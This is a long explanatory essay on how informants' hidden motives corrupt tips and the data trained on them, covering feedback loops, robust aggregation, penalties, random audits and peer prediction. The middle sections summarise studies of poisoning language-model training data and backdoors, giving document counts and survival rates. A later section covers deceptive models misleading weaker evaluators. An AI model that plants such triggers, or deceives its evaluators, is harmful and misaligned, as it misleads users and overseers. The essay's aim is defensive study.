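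A triage model also has an easier job than a research agent because it doesn't have to decide whether the tip is true. If it reports that the accuser is a landlord whose tenant owes him rent, an analyst can judge the tip. The experiments suggest asking the model separately, before it writes its summary, what the informant stands to gain and how he knows what he claims. Models judged the misleading advice far better when researchers asked them directly, and even a single sentence about incentives helped with the sponsored videos. An agency could test this by giving a model pairs of tips that are identical except for the debt and counting how often the debt appears in its answer.

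Hidden motives will remain harder to detect, and warnings about them will often be wrong. Suppose a model did as well on tips as the provenance audit did on datasets, flagging 77% of planted ones and 2% of honest ones. A planted tip would then be about 39 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one. But if one tip in a hundred were planted, only 28% of the flagged tips would be planted. An agency that deleted flagged tips would mostly delete honest ones, including some from frightened witnesses. It should instead use the flag to decide which original tips an analyst reads in full.

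## Training a model on data from people with an interest in the result

An accusation can influence an agency long after an analyst has dealt with it, because agencies train models on old cases. To build a model that ranks tips, engineers train it on past tips labeled with how each case turned out, and it learns which features go with which label. The easiest labels to use are ones the agency already has, such as whether officers made an arrest. The FBI trained its tip-scoring system on how its reviewers had handled earlier complaints.

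An arrest shows what officers decided, and the tip may have led to that decision. If soldiers arrest a shopkeeper on his neighbour's word, a clerk who then records the tip as a success is treating the accusation as evidence for itself.

Suppose 5% of the people on each side of a valley are insurgents, and the army receives 200 tips a year about each side. A northern clan wants the southerners' grazing land, and its members back up one another's false accusations. As a result, in the first year soldiers arrest 30% of the accused southerners but only 10% of the accused northerners. In the second year the army uses a model trained on these arrests, and has time to follow up only 200 of the 400 tips.

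| | Southerners | Northerners |
|---|---|---|
| First-year tips followed up | 200 | 200 |
| First-year arrests | 60 | 20 |
| Arrest rate the model learns | 30% | 10% |
| Second-year tips followed up | 200 | 0 |
| Second-year arrests | 60 | 0 |
| Arrest rate after two years | 30% | 5% |

The model ranks every tip about a southerner first. The gap between the two sides has grown from threefold to sixfold, even though the clan need not have told any new lies and may never have heard of the people soldiers arrest in the second year. This assumes that soldiers keep arresting the same share of accused southerners, and that clerks count a tip nobody followed up as a failure. If the clerks left those tips out, the gap would stay at threefold, but nothing would correct it. Deleting the village names from the data might not help either, since a model could pick up the same pattern from a dialect or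 a road.

Police forces that use software to decide where to patrol can have a similar problem. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove that such software can keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate, because officers find crime where they patrol. Including crimes reported by residents only weakened this loop, while correcting the data for where officers had been sent removed it. Residents' reports help only if people report crime where it happens, so a clan with a grievance could make the loop worse with false reports.

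### When the label is another phone call

Allegheny County's child abuse hotline used informants' reports directly as labels. The county's first risk score ran from August 2016 to November 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). It combined predictions of whether the authorities would remove a child from home and whether somebody would call about the child again. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that staff saw a single number from 1 to 20, which was the higher of the two scores for the family's highest-scoring child. A family could therefore get a 20 just because the model predicted another call.

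An estranged father who phones every month produces the outcome that the second model was trained to predict. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledged in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) that high scores could reflect "custody disputes" or other situations that lead to frequent calls about one issue. The version introduced in December 2018 predicted only removal.

Removal is a better label because a caller can't cause it alone. But the county learns whether an allegation would have led to removal only if staff investigate it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) examined this problem in 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014, each linking a call to a child. The paper proposes filling in some of the missing labels for dismissed calls with the staff's own judgment, in the kinds of cases where they consistently agree. That works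 if staff agree because they are right, but not if they agree because they have all heard the same rumour about a family, since the rumour would then determine the label.

### How many planted documents it takes

An interested party can also plant material in the public text on which companies train language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about the same number of planted documents can mislead a model even when it is trained on twenty times as much text. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up only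 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training. The number of bad examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

These results don't show that 250 documents can teach a model any false claim. The phrase that triggered the gibberish was chosen for the experiment, so honest documents hadn't taught the model a different response to it. Training data contains a huge number of true claims about Boeing that could counteract a false one, but it may contain none about a small-town shopkeeper, so the finding is probably most worrying for people about whom little has been written. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the effect would survive post-training, in which companies teach a model to follow instructions and refuse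 harmful requests. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the planted behaviour.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harmful behaviour planted in the original training text survives post-training. They used models of up to 4 billion parameters that could run commands on a computer. When 0.1% of the original training text was planted, the behaviour survived clean post-training and was stronger in larger models. With 2,500 planted documents, it appeared for only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 tries at each, though this figure comes from a single training run.

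A company that wants models to favour its products is closer to the informants described so far. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment left on a web page would end up in training data:

**3.4% of pages take comments × 72% survive text extraction × 5.5% survive filtering ≈ 0.13%**

Someone who tried pages at random would need to try about 190,000 to get 250 comments through, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages that accept comments. These are estimates from one public data pipeline. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, and many sites may block automated comments.

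They then trained models on comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the models preferred that company. In the figures below, planted text made up 0.1% of the training data.

| Model size | Clean, before post-training | Planted, before | Clean, after post-training | Planted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 55% | 74% | 57% | 64% |
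| 1.3 billion parameters | 53% | 72% | 51% | 54% |

Post-training removed most of the bias, and more of it in the larger model. Hu and colleagues found that their planted behaviour grew stronger with model size, but it was a fixed response to a particular cue, which ordinary post-training does not affect, rather than a general opinion like the bias above. Both studies used models far smaller than commercial ones, so neither trend is a safe guide to how commercial models would behave.

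Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the gibberish but kept about two thirds of the false claims, so plain opinions have an advantage over gibberish for the person planting them.

### Ratings from ordinary users

Companies also train models on users' ratings of their answers. A user can't write the answers that go into the training data, but he can choose what to ask and which answers to reward. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who spread false information this way. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them from the attacker. In multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model's rate of choosing the false answer rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine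 check would have missed the problem.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At that level of poisoning, it reverted to its original answer. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings, the model gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

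Honest ratings didn't weaken the attack much. In a test with fake financial news, a model trained on 100 bad ratings among 10,000 honest ones still chose the false answer 73% of the time in multiple choice, compared with 34% when there were no bad ratings. The 34% rate shows how poorly the model understood the subject to begin with.

Other work on preferences found smaller effects. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested an attack that tried to make models express unprompted hostility to AI. When 10% of the comparisons between answers in the training data were bad, the attack worked 30% of the time on one model and 7% on another. Companies may also filter ratings before using them, which Hillel and colleagues could not test.

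### Medians, trimmed means and the breakdown point

A service that can't tell which reports are false can still combine them in a way that limits the damage. Suppose nine informants estimate how many fighters are in a village. Seven honest ones estimate 10, and two who want the army to attack it claim 500. The mean is 119, and an army relying on it would send a large force to a village with ten fighters. The median, the middle value once the estimates are in order, is still 10. But if five of the nine claim 500, the median is 500.

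The breakdown point is the share of bad reports beyond which liars can push the combined answer as far as they like. For the mean it is zero, because a single extreme report can move it any distance. For the median it is just under half, so with nine reports it can withstand four liars. No method that treats all informants alike can do better, because if the liars agree with each other and the honest informants do too, the method can't tell which group is lying when five informants say one thing and four say another.

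A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. If the army drops two from each end, it removes two false claims of 500 and the answer is 10. With three false claims, one remains and the answer is 108. Trimming therefore protects against fewer liars than the median does, but it uses more of the honest estimates, which helps when those vary.

An estimate can still be wrong when the share of liars is below the breakdown point. Suppose five honest informants estimate 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, and four liars claim 500. The median is 14, the highest honest estimate, instead of 10. The liars could get the same result by claiming 15, which would look much less suspicious. For a yes-or-no accusation, such as whether the shopkeeper stores weapons, there are no extreme values to remove, and the median is just a majority vote.

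### Separate models and a vote

Voting can also protect a trained model. In 2021 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed deep partition aggregation, which divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists their work among defences that act during training.

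Suppose an army divides 9,000 labelled tips into nine parts by a fixed rule and trains a separate model on each. Seven of the models rank a new tip as low priority and two rank it as high. Each labelled tip is in only one part, so one planted tip can change at most one vote. Two planted tips could narrow the vote to 5 to 4 without changing the result, but three could reverse it. In general, the result holds as long as the number of planted tips is less than half the gap between the winner and the runner-up.

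This is a proof that a particular decision would have been the same without those few planted tips, however clever they were. The decision may still be wrong. If the remaining 8,998 tips are biased against southerners, all nine models may share that bias.

The guarantees also cover only small numbers of planted examples. With a standard set of 50,000 small photographs, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against up to nine planted ones. With handwritten digits, an easier task, the limit was more than 500. Each model tends to be less accurate because it learns from a fraction of the data, and training many separate copies of a large language model would be very expensive.

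An informant who sends nine tips could affect all nine models. The army could prevent this by putting all of an informant's tips in the same part of the data, so that the guarantee applied to a number of informants rather than a number of tips. To protect itself from the northern clan, it would have to put all of the clan's tips in one part, which requires knowing who belongs to the clan.

### How much a biased contributor can reveal

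These defences treat a contributor as either honest or bad. Many informants are somewhere in between, because they want the army to know roughly what is happening but also want its decisions to favour them. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such a person can communicate through what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that take no money or effort to send and that the receiver can't verify.

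Suppose a village head knows how dangerous his area is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the army knows only that every value is equally likely. The army wants to match its protection to the true danger. He wants protection 0.1 higher than that, and the army knows it. If he reports 0.5, the army will suspect that he has added 0.1 and subtract it. He will expect this and add more, and the army will subtract more. The army therefore can't rely on an exact number from him, though a vaguer report can still be credible.

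With a bias of 0.1, he can credibly tell the army only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If he reports "low", the army assumes the average of that range and provides 0.15. If he reports "high", it provides 0.65. When the true danger is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he has no preference. Below 0.3 he does better by reporting "low", and above it by reporting "high".

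An informant with bias *b* can send at most *n* distinct messages, where *n* is the largest whole number for which 2*b* × *n*(*n* − 1) is less than 1. The last column measures the army's uncertainty by variance, the average squared error of its best guess.

| Bias | Ranges the army can tell apart | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0–0.04, 0.04–0.16, 0.16–0.36, 0.36–0.64, 0.64–1 | 92% |
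| 0.05 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 0–1 | 0% |

An informant who wants to exaggerate is most informative when he reports little danger, so the ranges are narrower at the low end. Once his bias reaches 0.25, the army learns nothing from him. The table shows the best case, because another stable outcome is always possible, in which he reports at random and the army ignores him.

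*Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to training data. In its model, a contributor has a private dataset and chooses which dataset to hand over, knowing that the learner will take the contributor's interests into account when interpreting it. For example, a lender's customers might want a scoring system that gives more weight to income than the true data justifies. The paper is mainly about users protecting themselves from a biased AI company, but the mathematics depends only on the gap between the two sides' preferences, so it also fits a biased contributor. With one quantity to learn and every value equally likely, the limit is again a bias of 0.25.

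The result is more hopeful when there are several things to learn. Aryal and colleagues prove that some communication is then possible however large the contributor's bias, if the prior is symmetrical in every direction around its average. The contributor can be truthful about questions on which both sides want the same answer. A landlord who wants his tenant deported has no reason to lie about which floor the tenant lives on. An agency could therefore train on the facts a contributor doesn't care about and leave out the accusation.

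This is hard to apply to informants mainly because the army has to know how biased they are. Suppose it believes the village head's bias is 0.1 when it is really 0.3. He will report "high" whenever the danger is above 0.1, or nine times out of ten, and the army will provide 0.65 although the average danger in those cases is 0.55. An informant who hides a motive gains because the army underestimates his bias. The theory also assumes that an informant loses nothing by lying, which penalties and checks can change.

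### Contributors who inflate their own value

Some organisations train a model together without sharing their data. For example, each hospital in a group trains a copy on its own patients' data and sends the changes to a central server, which combines them. The server can estimate each member's contribution by checking how much that member's changes improve the model. The group can use these estimates to divide money or decide who stays, which gives members a reason to look useful.

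Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, tested whether one member of ten could raise its score dishonestly. They let the lowest-scoring member add artificial examples, mostly of categories missing from its real data. Across nine combinations of image dataset and model, that member rose from last place to somewhere between second and seventh. The shared model's accuracy fell by at most 4.4 percentage points, and in three cases it improved. Members who already ranked near the top gained little.

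The cases where accuracy rose are harder to call cheating. In one, the model improved from 70% to 77%, so the artificial examples may have been useful, and the member may have earned part of its higher score. The deception would then be presenting them as real data. But the score doesn't show whether a hospital treated rare patients or invented them.

The researchers also tried a common defence, which discards changes that look different from everyone else's. It identified the dishonest member at most 2% of the time, compared with 10% for picking a member at random. The dishonest member had designed its changes to resemble the others'.

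### When informants break the defences' assumptions

Medians, trimming and voting work only if honest contributors outnumber dishonest ones on the specific question being asked, and an honest majority overall doesn't guarantee that. Suppose an army has 10,000 reports from a province and only 100 are false. If all 100 accuse people in one hamlet, and honest people have sent only 20 reports about it, then 83% of the army's reports about the hamlet are false. An engineer who checked all 10,000 reports together would find that 1% were false and wrongly conclude that the median was safe.

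Witnesses are likely to share an interest wherever few people can see the target. If only one clan's land overlooks a compound, every eyewitness belongs to that clan, and adding eyewitnesses only adds more of its members. At Guantánamo, the people who could claim to have seen a man at a training camp were mostly other prisoners. Voting among witnesses works much better for a bomb on a busy road, because people from every faction drive past it and have reason to want it removed.

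Trimming and other filters for unusual data rely on false reports standing out. But an informant who wants soldiers to believe him accuses the sort of person they already suspect. If most reports from a hamlet are coordinated accusations, these filters can flag an honest neighbour's denial as the unusual report.

False data can also look normal in every simple count. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, changed how often two features occurred together without changing how often each occurred. Suppose a file of 1,000 people contains 500 northerners and 500 southerners, with 50 insurgents in each group. If someone switches the labels so that 90 of the 100 insurgents are southerners, the file still has 500 people from each side and 100 insurgents, so a clerk who checks the totals will find nothing wrong.

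Mohus and colleagues tested this on models that generate images, not on files about people. Comparing pairs of features would reveal the change only if the clerk knew the true pairing. The Allegheny data, with over 800 variables for each referral, would also give the clerk more than 300,000 pairs to compare.

Many of the remaining defences need some data that the defender already trusts. The survey of multi-modal models describes methods that use a small clean set to detect a poisoned model or correct its behaviour. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that mixing in clean data can weaken an attack that gets past filters, but only if the defender has enough clean data. To make a clean set of accusations, somebody has to find out what each accused person really did, whereas people can check photographs of cats by looking at them.

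An agency's own records are a poor substitute for clean data. A model tested against the Guantánamo tribunals' verdicts, which mostly repeated the military's evidence, would score well by treating the informants' reports as true. In the valley, the army's arrest records would seem to confirm its model's predictions about southerners. To get clean data, soldiers would have to investigate some of the tips about northerners that the model had ranked last, and reinvestigate the southerners without relying on anyone in the northern clan.

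## Payment rules and random checks that make false reports costly

Investigating some tips at random, including those a model had ranked last, would give soldiers clean training data and increase informants' risk of being caught in a lie. That risk matters because rewards make more people willing to lie, at least in experiments.

### Experiments with false confessions

In law, a secondary confession is an informant's report that someone else has confessed. The psychologists Swanner, Beike and Cole published the first experiment on false secondary confessions in 2010. According to the University of Arkansas' *Research Shows an Incentive to Snitch Produces False Information*, each of the 129 participants worked at a computer next to someone secretly helping the researchers. The computer appeared to crash and lose data, and the helper either admitted or denied causing it. The researchers then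 asked the participant to sign a statement that the helper had admitted it. Some participants had an incentive to sign because they had heard that whoever caused the crash would have to return for a second session. The incentive made participants more likely to sign when the helper had denied causing the crash, but not when the helper had admitted it.

In 2017, Robertson and Winkelman tested larger rewards in *Incentives, Lies, and Disclosure*. They asked 440 people to imagine facing up to three years in prison for a minor felony, in a cell next to a murder suspect. Some read that the suspect had confessed to them, and the rest read that he hadn't. A prosecutor in the scenario then offered them as many as four deals, each better than the last, to testify that the suspect had confessed. The researchers took the facts from the case of Ron Williamson, whom a jury convicted after a witness described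 a jailhouse confession, and who was later exonerated.

| Offer | Would testify if it was true | Would testify if it was false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter sentence | 75% | 7% | 10.7 |
| Even shorter sentence, no fines | 78% | 10% | 7.8 |
| Full immunity | 92% | 15% | 6.1 |
| Immunity and a few thousand dollars a month | 94% | 20% | 4.7 |

Better offers brought in slightly more true testimony than false, but they cut the testimony's value as evidence by more than half. In the invented town, a bounty likewise cut the share of accurate reports from 80% to 23%.

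These people were only imagining prison, and some may not have admitted that they would lie. *A Snitching Enterprise* (Jenkins, Le Grand and colleagues, 2022) reports similar results from two experiments with members of the public. In the first, 27% were willing to testify falsely against another inmate, and in the second, 17% were.

In another experiment, Robertson and Winkelman asked people to imagine being an aide whose boss was wrongly suspected of bribery. When immunity depended on helping the prosecution, 51% were willing to lie, compared with 28% when the aide already had immunity whatever he said. An army could apply this by paying an informant for his time, or for answering a question, before it knows whom he will accuse. Some informants would probably still lie, since 28% of participants were willing to do so for no reward. Robertson and Winkelman suspect that some of these participants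 deferred to the government's view of the case or felt grateful for the immunity.

Telling the decision-maker about the reward did not help much. Other participants acted as jurors in the bribery case, and 25% voted to convict when the aide did not testify. That rose to 44% when he testified in exchange for immunity and 50% when his immunity had no conditions, though the gap between those two figures could be due to chance. The jurors who heard about the exchange guessed, on average, that 40% of witnesses would lie for such a deal, but they apparently didn't apply this to the witness in front of them. The AI models similarly followed bad advice that they could recognise when asked.

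Prosecutors can also approach more than one prisoner. If they approach twelve, and each has a 20% chance of lying, there is a 93% chance that at least one will. A jury that hears only from the one who testifies would give his report a likelihood ratio of 4.7. But prosecutors would find at least one such witness 93% of the time even if the story were false, so the likelihood ratio for finding one can't exceed 1.07. An overseer who pays for information therefore needs to know how many people received the same offer and said nothing useful.

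False testimony of this kind has sent people to prison. The National Registry of Exonerations reported in 2015 that jailhouse informants had testified in about 8% of the wrongful convictions it had recorded. Mecikalski, Street and colleagues (2025), in *Law, Research, and Recommendations Regarding Jailhouse Informant Witnesses*, argue that jurors struggle to judge how reliable such witnesses are. *Manufacturing False Convictions*, which also uses exoneration data, links the use of jailhouse informants to patterns of official misconduct, so the informants may not be solely to blame. These findings don't give an error rate for informant testimony, because nobody knows how many convictions rest on truthful informants or how many wrongful convictions remain undiscovered.

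### Why whistleblower rewards work better

The evidence on whistleblowers is more encouraging. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the government and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied appeals court rulings that increased the financial incentive to bring these lawsuits in some parts of the country. People filed more lawsuits, the government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. Many additional false claims should have lowered both shares. A settlement doesn't prove fraud, since a company may pay to end a weak case, but the results give little sign that larger rewards mainly attracted false claims.

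Prisoners who inform and whistleblowers differ mainly in what they are rewarded for. A prisoner is rewarded for testifying about a conversation with the accused, and often only the two of them know whether it took place. A whistleblower gets nothing unless the government recovers money, usually after lawyers have spent years going through documents the whistleblower didn't write. The accused company can afford to fight a false claim, and a whistleblower who makes one may lose their career.

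Rewarding only proven reports doesn't keep out worthless ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers only after it wins a large penalty. Yet two people sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips it received in the 2024 financial year. People can keep sending tips that have little chance of earning a reward because each one takes almost no effort.

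In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (2021), Paolo Buccirossi, Giovanni Immordino and Giancarlo Spagnolo conclude from a mathematical model that larger rewards need tougher penalties for false reports and courts accurate enough to tell true reports from false ones. They think reward programmes won't work where courts are unreliable. An army fighting a civil war usually lacks reliable courts.

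### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a false report passes the army's check with probability *q*. If it passes, the informant collects a reward *R*, and if it fails, he pays a penalty *P*. He also has a grudge, and making the report is worth *G* to him whether or not it passes. He does better by keeping quiet if:

**(1 − *q*) × *P* > *q* × *R* + *G***

Suppose an informant files a false report that has a one in five chance of passing a check. He receives $5,000 if it passes, and acting on his grudge is worth $1,000 to him either way, so he expects to gain $2,000 before any penalty. The penalty must exceed $2,500 to deter him, because he has only an 80% chance of paying it.

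| Chance that a false report passes | Minimum penalty, $5,000 reward | Minimum penalty, $10,000 reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,316 | $1,579 |
| 20% | $2,500 | $3,750 |
| 50% | $7,000 | $12,000 |
| 80% | $25,000 | $45,000 |
| 90% | $55,000 | $100,000 |

As checks get weaker, the penalty needed to deter false reports soon becomes unrealistic. Even a good check has little effect if soldiers seldom carry it out. If they check one report in ten and catch 80% of the false ones they check, 92% of all false reports pass and the penalty must exceed $70,000.

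The army could pay only for reports it has checked. That would reduce the minimum penalty to $13,750, but nine out of ten honest informants would go unpaid. Almost all of the remaining penalty is needed to outweigh the informant's grudge. The army can withhold his payment, but not the satisfaction he gets from a search, which frightens the shopkeeper even if soldiers find nothing. If the informant were satisfied only when his lie succeeded, the original minimum of $2,500 would fall to $1,500.

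Penalties can also silence honest people who aren't sure of what they saw. When half of all false reports pass, the penalty must be above $7,000 to deter lying. But an honest witness who thinks his report has a 60% chance of passing expects to earn $3,000, and he will keep quiet if the penalty is above $7,500. To deter liars without silencing him, the army must set the penalty between $7,000 and $7,500. It could punish only people it can prove lied, but then more liars would escape. Better checks help with both problems, because they catch more lies and give honest witnesses more confidence that the army will believe them.

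### Informants with nothing to lose

A $2,500 fine doesn't deter someone who can't pay it, and a few more years in prison do little to deter someone already serving life. Captors who took bounties for the men at Guantánamo often disappeared soon afterwards, so nobody could have punished them. An anonymous informant faces effectively no penalty, so any reward or grudge is enough to make lying worthwhile.

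An army can pay a regular informant in instalments so that he has something to lose if it drops him. If he expects $200 a month for the next two years, being dropped would cost him $4,800, more than the $2,500 needed in the first example. This works badly when he is about to lose access to his sources, because the payments would soon end anyway.

Anonymity is harder to deal with because it protects honest witnesses as well as liars. The SEC lets people who want a reward report anonymously, but only through a lawyer who checks their identity, and they must identify themselves to the SEC before it pays them. A tip line could instead give each informant a code number, use it to track their record, and refuse to pay known liars, although a liar could call again and ask for a new number.

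### Checking a random sample

Armies and agencies mostly check only the reports they act on, so they don't know the error rate of the rest. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 tips, acts on 200 and finds that 150 of those were right. It may report an accuracy of 75%. But if nobody checked the other 800, the share of all tips that were true could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. The agency may be ignoring hundreds of good warnings, or storing hundreds of false accusations that it will later use to train a model.

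Informants can also learn which tips the agency checks. If soldiers follow up only tips about explosives, an informant can safely accuse a rival of something less serious, and the accusation will stay in the rival's file.

To estimate how many reports are false, the agency should draw a random sample from all of them, including the ones it dismissed, after the informants have sent them in. The investigators shouldn't know which tips the agency believed. If at least 5% of the reports are false, the chance that 59 random checks find no false ones is at most 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. So an agency that finds none in 59 checks can be 95% confident that the false rate is below 5%.

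| Largest false rate the agency would accept | Checks needed if none turns out false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers are almost the same whether the agency has 10,000 reports or a million. If one check finds a false report, the agency needs 93 checks instead of 59 to support the same claim. If its investigators miss one false report in five, it needs 74 checks that find no false reports.

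The result applies only to the whole group from which the agency drew the sample. To catch false reports concentrated in one hamlet, the agency would have to draw a separate sample for each place or type of accusation it worries about. A random check can also send soldiers to the home of someone whose accuser nobody believed, so investigators should begin with records and discreet questions.

There is good evidence that self-interested people report differently when they expect a check. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. In some villages, he had officials told in advance that government auditors would definitely examine the project, when the usual chance was about 4%. The share of spending that independent engineers couldn't account for fell by about eight percentage points.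 Much was still missing, perhaps because officials knew that an audit wouldn't always lead to punishment.

### Paying informants for agreement

Some reports can't be checked at any reasonable cost. Peer prediction is a way of paying people for how well their reports predict what others report, without anyone learning the truth. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed an early version in 2005. In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh described a simple rule for yes-or-no questions:

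**score = rate of agreement on the same question − rate of agreement on different questions**

Suppose two informants report which houses on a long street are occupied. Half the houses are occupied, and each informant judges a house correctly 80% of the time. The second part of the rule compares one informant's report on one house with the other informant's report on a different house, which removes any agreement due to habit.

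| What the informants do | Agreement on the same house | Agreement on different houses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 68% | 50% | 18 |
| One is honest, the other always says "occupied" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always say "occupied" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both say "occupied" if the house number is even | 100% | 50% | 50 |

If one informant is honest, the other does best by being honest too. But if they collude using the house numbers, they earn nearly three times as much as they would for telling the truth, without looking at any houses. Informants may also agree without meeting if both assume that run-down houses are empty, whether or not the assumption is right.

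In 2016 Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown proved that peer prediction can't avoid this problem when people can coordinate using a clue that takes little effort to get. They compared it with a simpler scheme, in which the organiser checks a few random reports against the truth, pays for accuracy on those and pays a fixed amount for the rest. The simpler scheme encouraged honesty with fewer checks than a large class of peer prediction methods needed. So an army that can check some reports at random probably doesn't need peer prediction.

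Paying informants when their reports match other people's works badly for tips. There may be only one witness, which leaves no other report to compare. An informant with a grudge may willingly give up his fee to harm a rival, and an honest informant who notices something everyone else has missed would lose money by reporting it.

The method fits AI systems better, because a researcher can ask several models the same thousands of questions. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2025), Shengwei Xu and colleagues scored reviews of scientific papers, including some written by models, on how much information each shared with another review of the same paper. Rewording or padding a review could raise the mark GPT-4o gave it as a judge, but the shared-information score was harder to manipulate in this way.

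*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, applied peer prediction to models that might deceive their evaluators. A small model measured how much one model's answer helped it predict another's. When a small model judged the answers directly, it did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. But models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, just as the two informants might share an assumption about run-down houses, so a high score could reflect a common error.

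### Acting on a report without exposing the informant

Random checks can also protect honest informants, because an investigation then doesn't reveal that someone complained. Suppose villagers know that a local militia commander is extorting money. If the army investigates him only after a complaint, he will know that somebody talked, and he can threaten in advance to punish anyone who does. The villagers stay silent, and the army concludes that he is honest.

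Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel studied this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), assuming that the army can't verify complaints. In their solution, the army sometimes investigates commanders nobody has complained about and sometimes does nothing after a complaint, so an investigation is weaker evidence that anyone complained.

Suppose it investigates 60% of the commanders who have been complained about and 30% of the others, and that 10% of all commanders have been complained about. A complaint then doubles a commander's chance of being investigated (a likelihood ratio of 2). By Bayes' rule, an investigated commander should think there is only an 18% chance that anyone complained about him, whereas under the old policy he would have been certain.

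Under this policy, the army leaves 40% of complaints uninvestigated and spends time investigating commanders nobody accused. But a malicious villager also gains less from lying, because his complaint only raises the chance of an investigation from 30% to 60%. The policy only works if the commanders know about it and the army sticks to it even when a complaint seems convincing.

An experiment by Laura Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), supports the main idea. They surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by phone. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so managers couldn't be sure that a recorded complaint came from the worker. After adjusting for the complaints added at random, the researchers found almost four times as many reports of physical harassment, up from 1.5% of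 workers, and a similar increase for sexual harassment. They couldn't verify the extra reports, but workers weren't rewarded for making them up.

### The companies that ICE pays to find people

ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, pays private companies to find out where immigrants live or work. Debt collectors have long used this practice, called skip tracing. Unlike bounty hunters in Afghanistan, these contractors can't choose whom to accuse, because ICE supplies the names. But they can report a wrong address, and officers may then go to the wrong person's home.

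#### Fees and bonuses

In November 2025 ICE invited companies to bid for work on about 1.5 million cases, with roughly 50,000 a month for each company. HigherGov's *Skip Tracing Services* (2025) reproduces the notice, which set a minimum of $7.5 million and a maximum of $281.25 million per contract. According to a WIRED article republished as Reader Supported News' *ICE Offers Up to $280 Million to Immigrant-Tracking ‘Bounty Hunter’ Firms*, the companies earn a fixed price for each case plus bonuses for speed and accuracy, and ICE let them propose the bonus rates.

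Companies earn the speed bonuses by verifying a person's location within one or two weeks, according to an analysis by the American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE agents aren’t solely on the streets* (2026). ICE officials told contractors they wanted cases finished "as quickly as possible", according to Washington Post reporting cited by The Marshall Project (2026).

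In August 2026 ICE bought much more of this work. *ICE triples its orders to the private firms hunting immigrants* (Isenberg, 2026) republished part of a report by Project Salt Box, a group that tracks immigration contracts, which put the new orders at $57.1 million across 14 companies. Each order was almost exactly three times the size of the company's December 2025 order. Constellation's, for example, rose from $767,468.75 to $2,302,406.25. *Follow the Money* (Chapin, Wriston and m., 2026) adds that ICE originally asked the companies to locate 1.2 million people over two years. A larger order doesn't show that a company's addresses were accurate, and tripling every order suggests that ICE wasn't using the orders to reward the more accurate companies.

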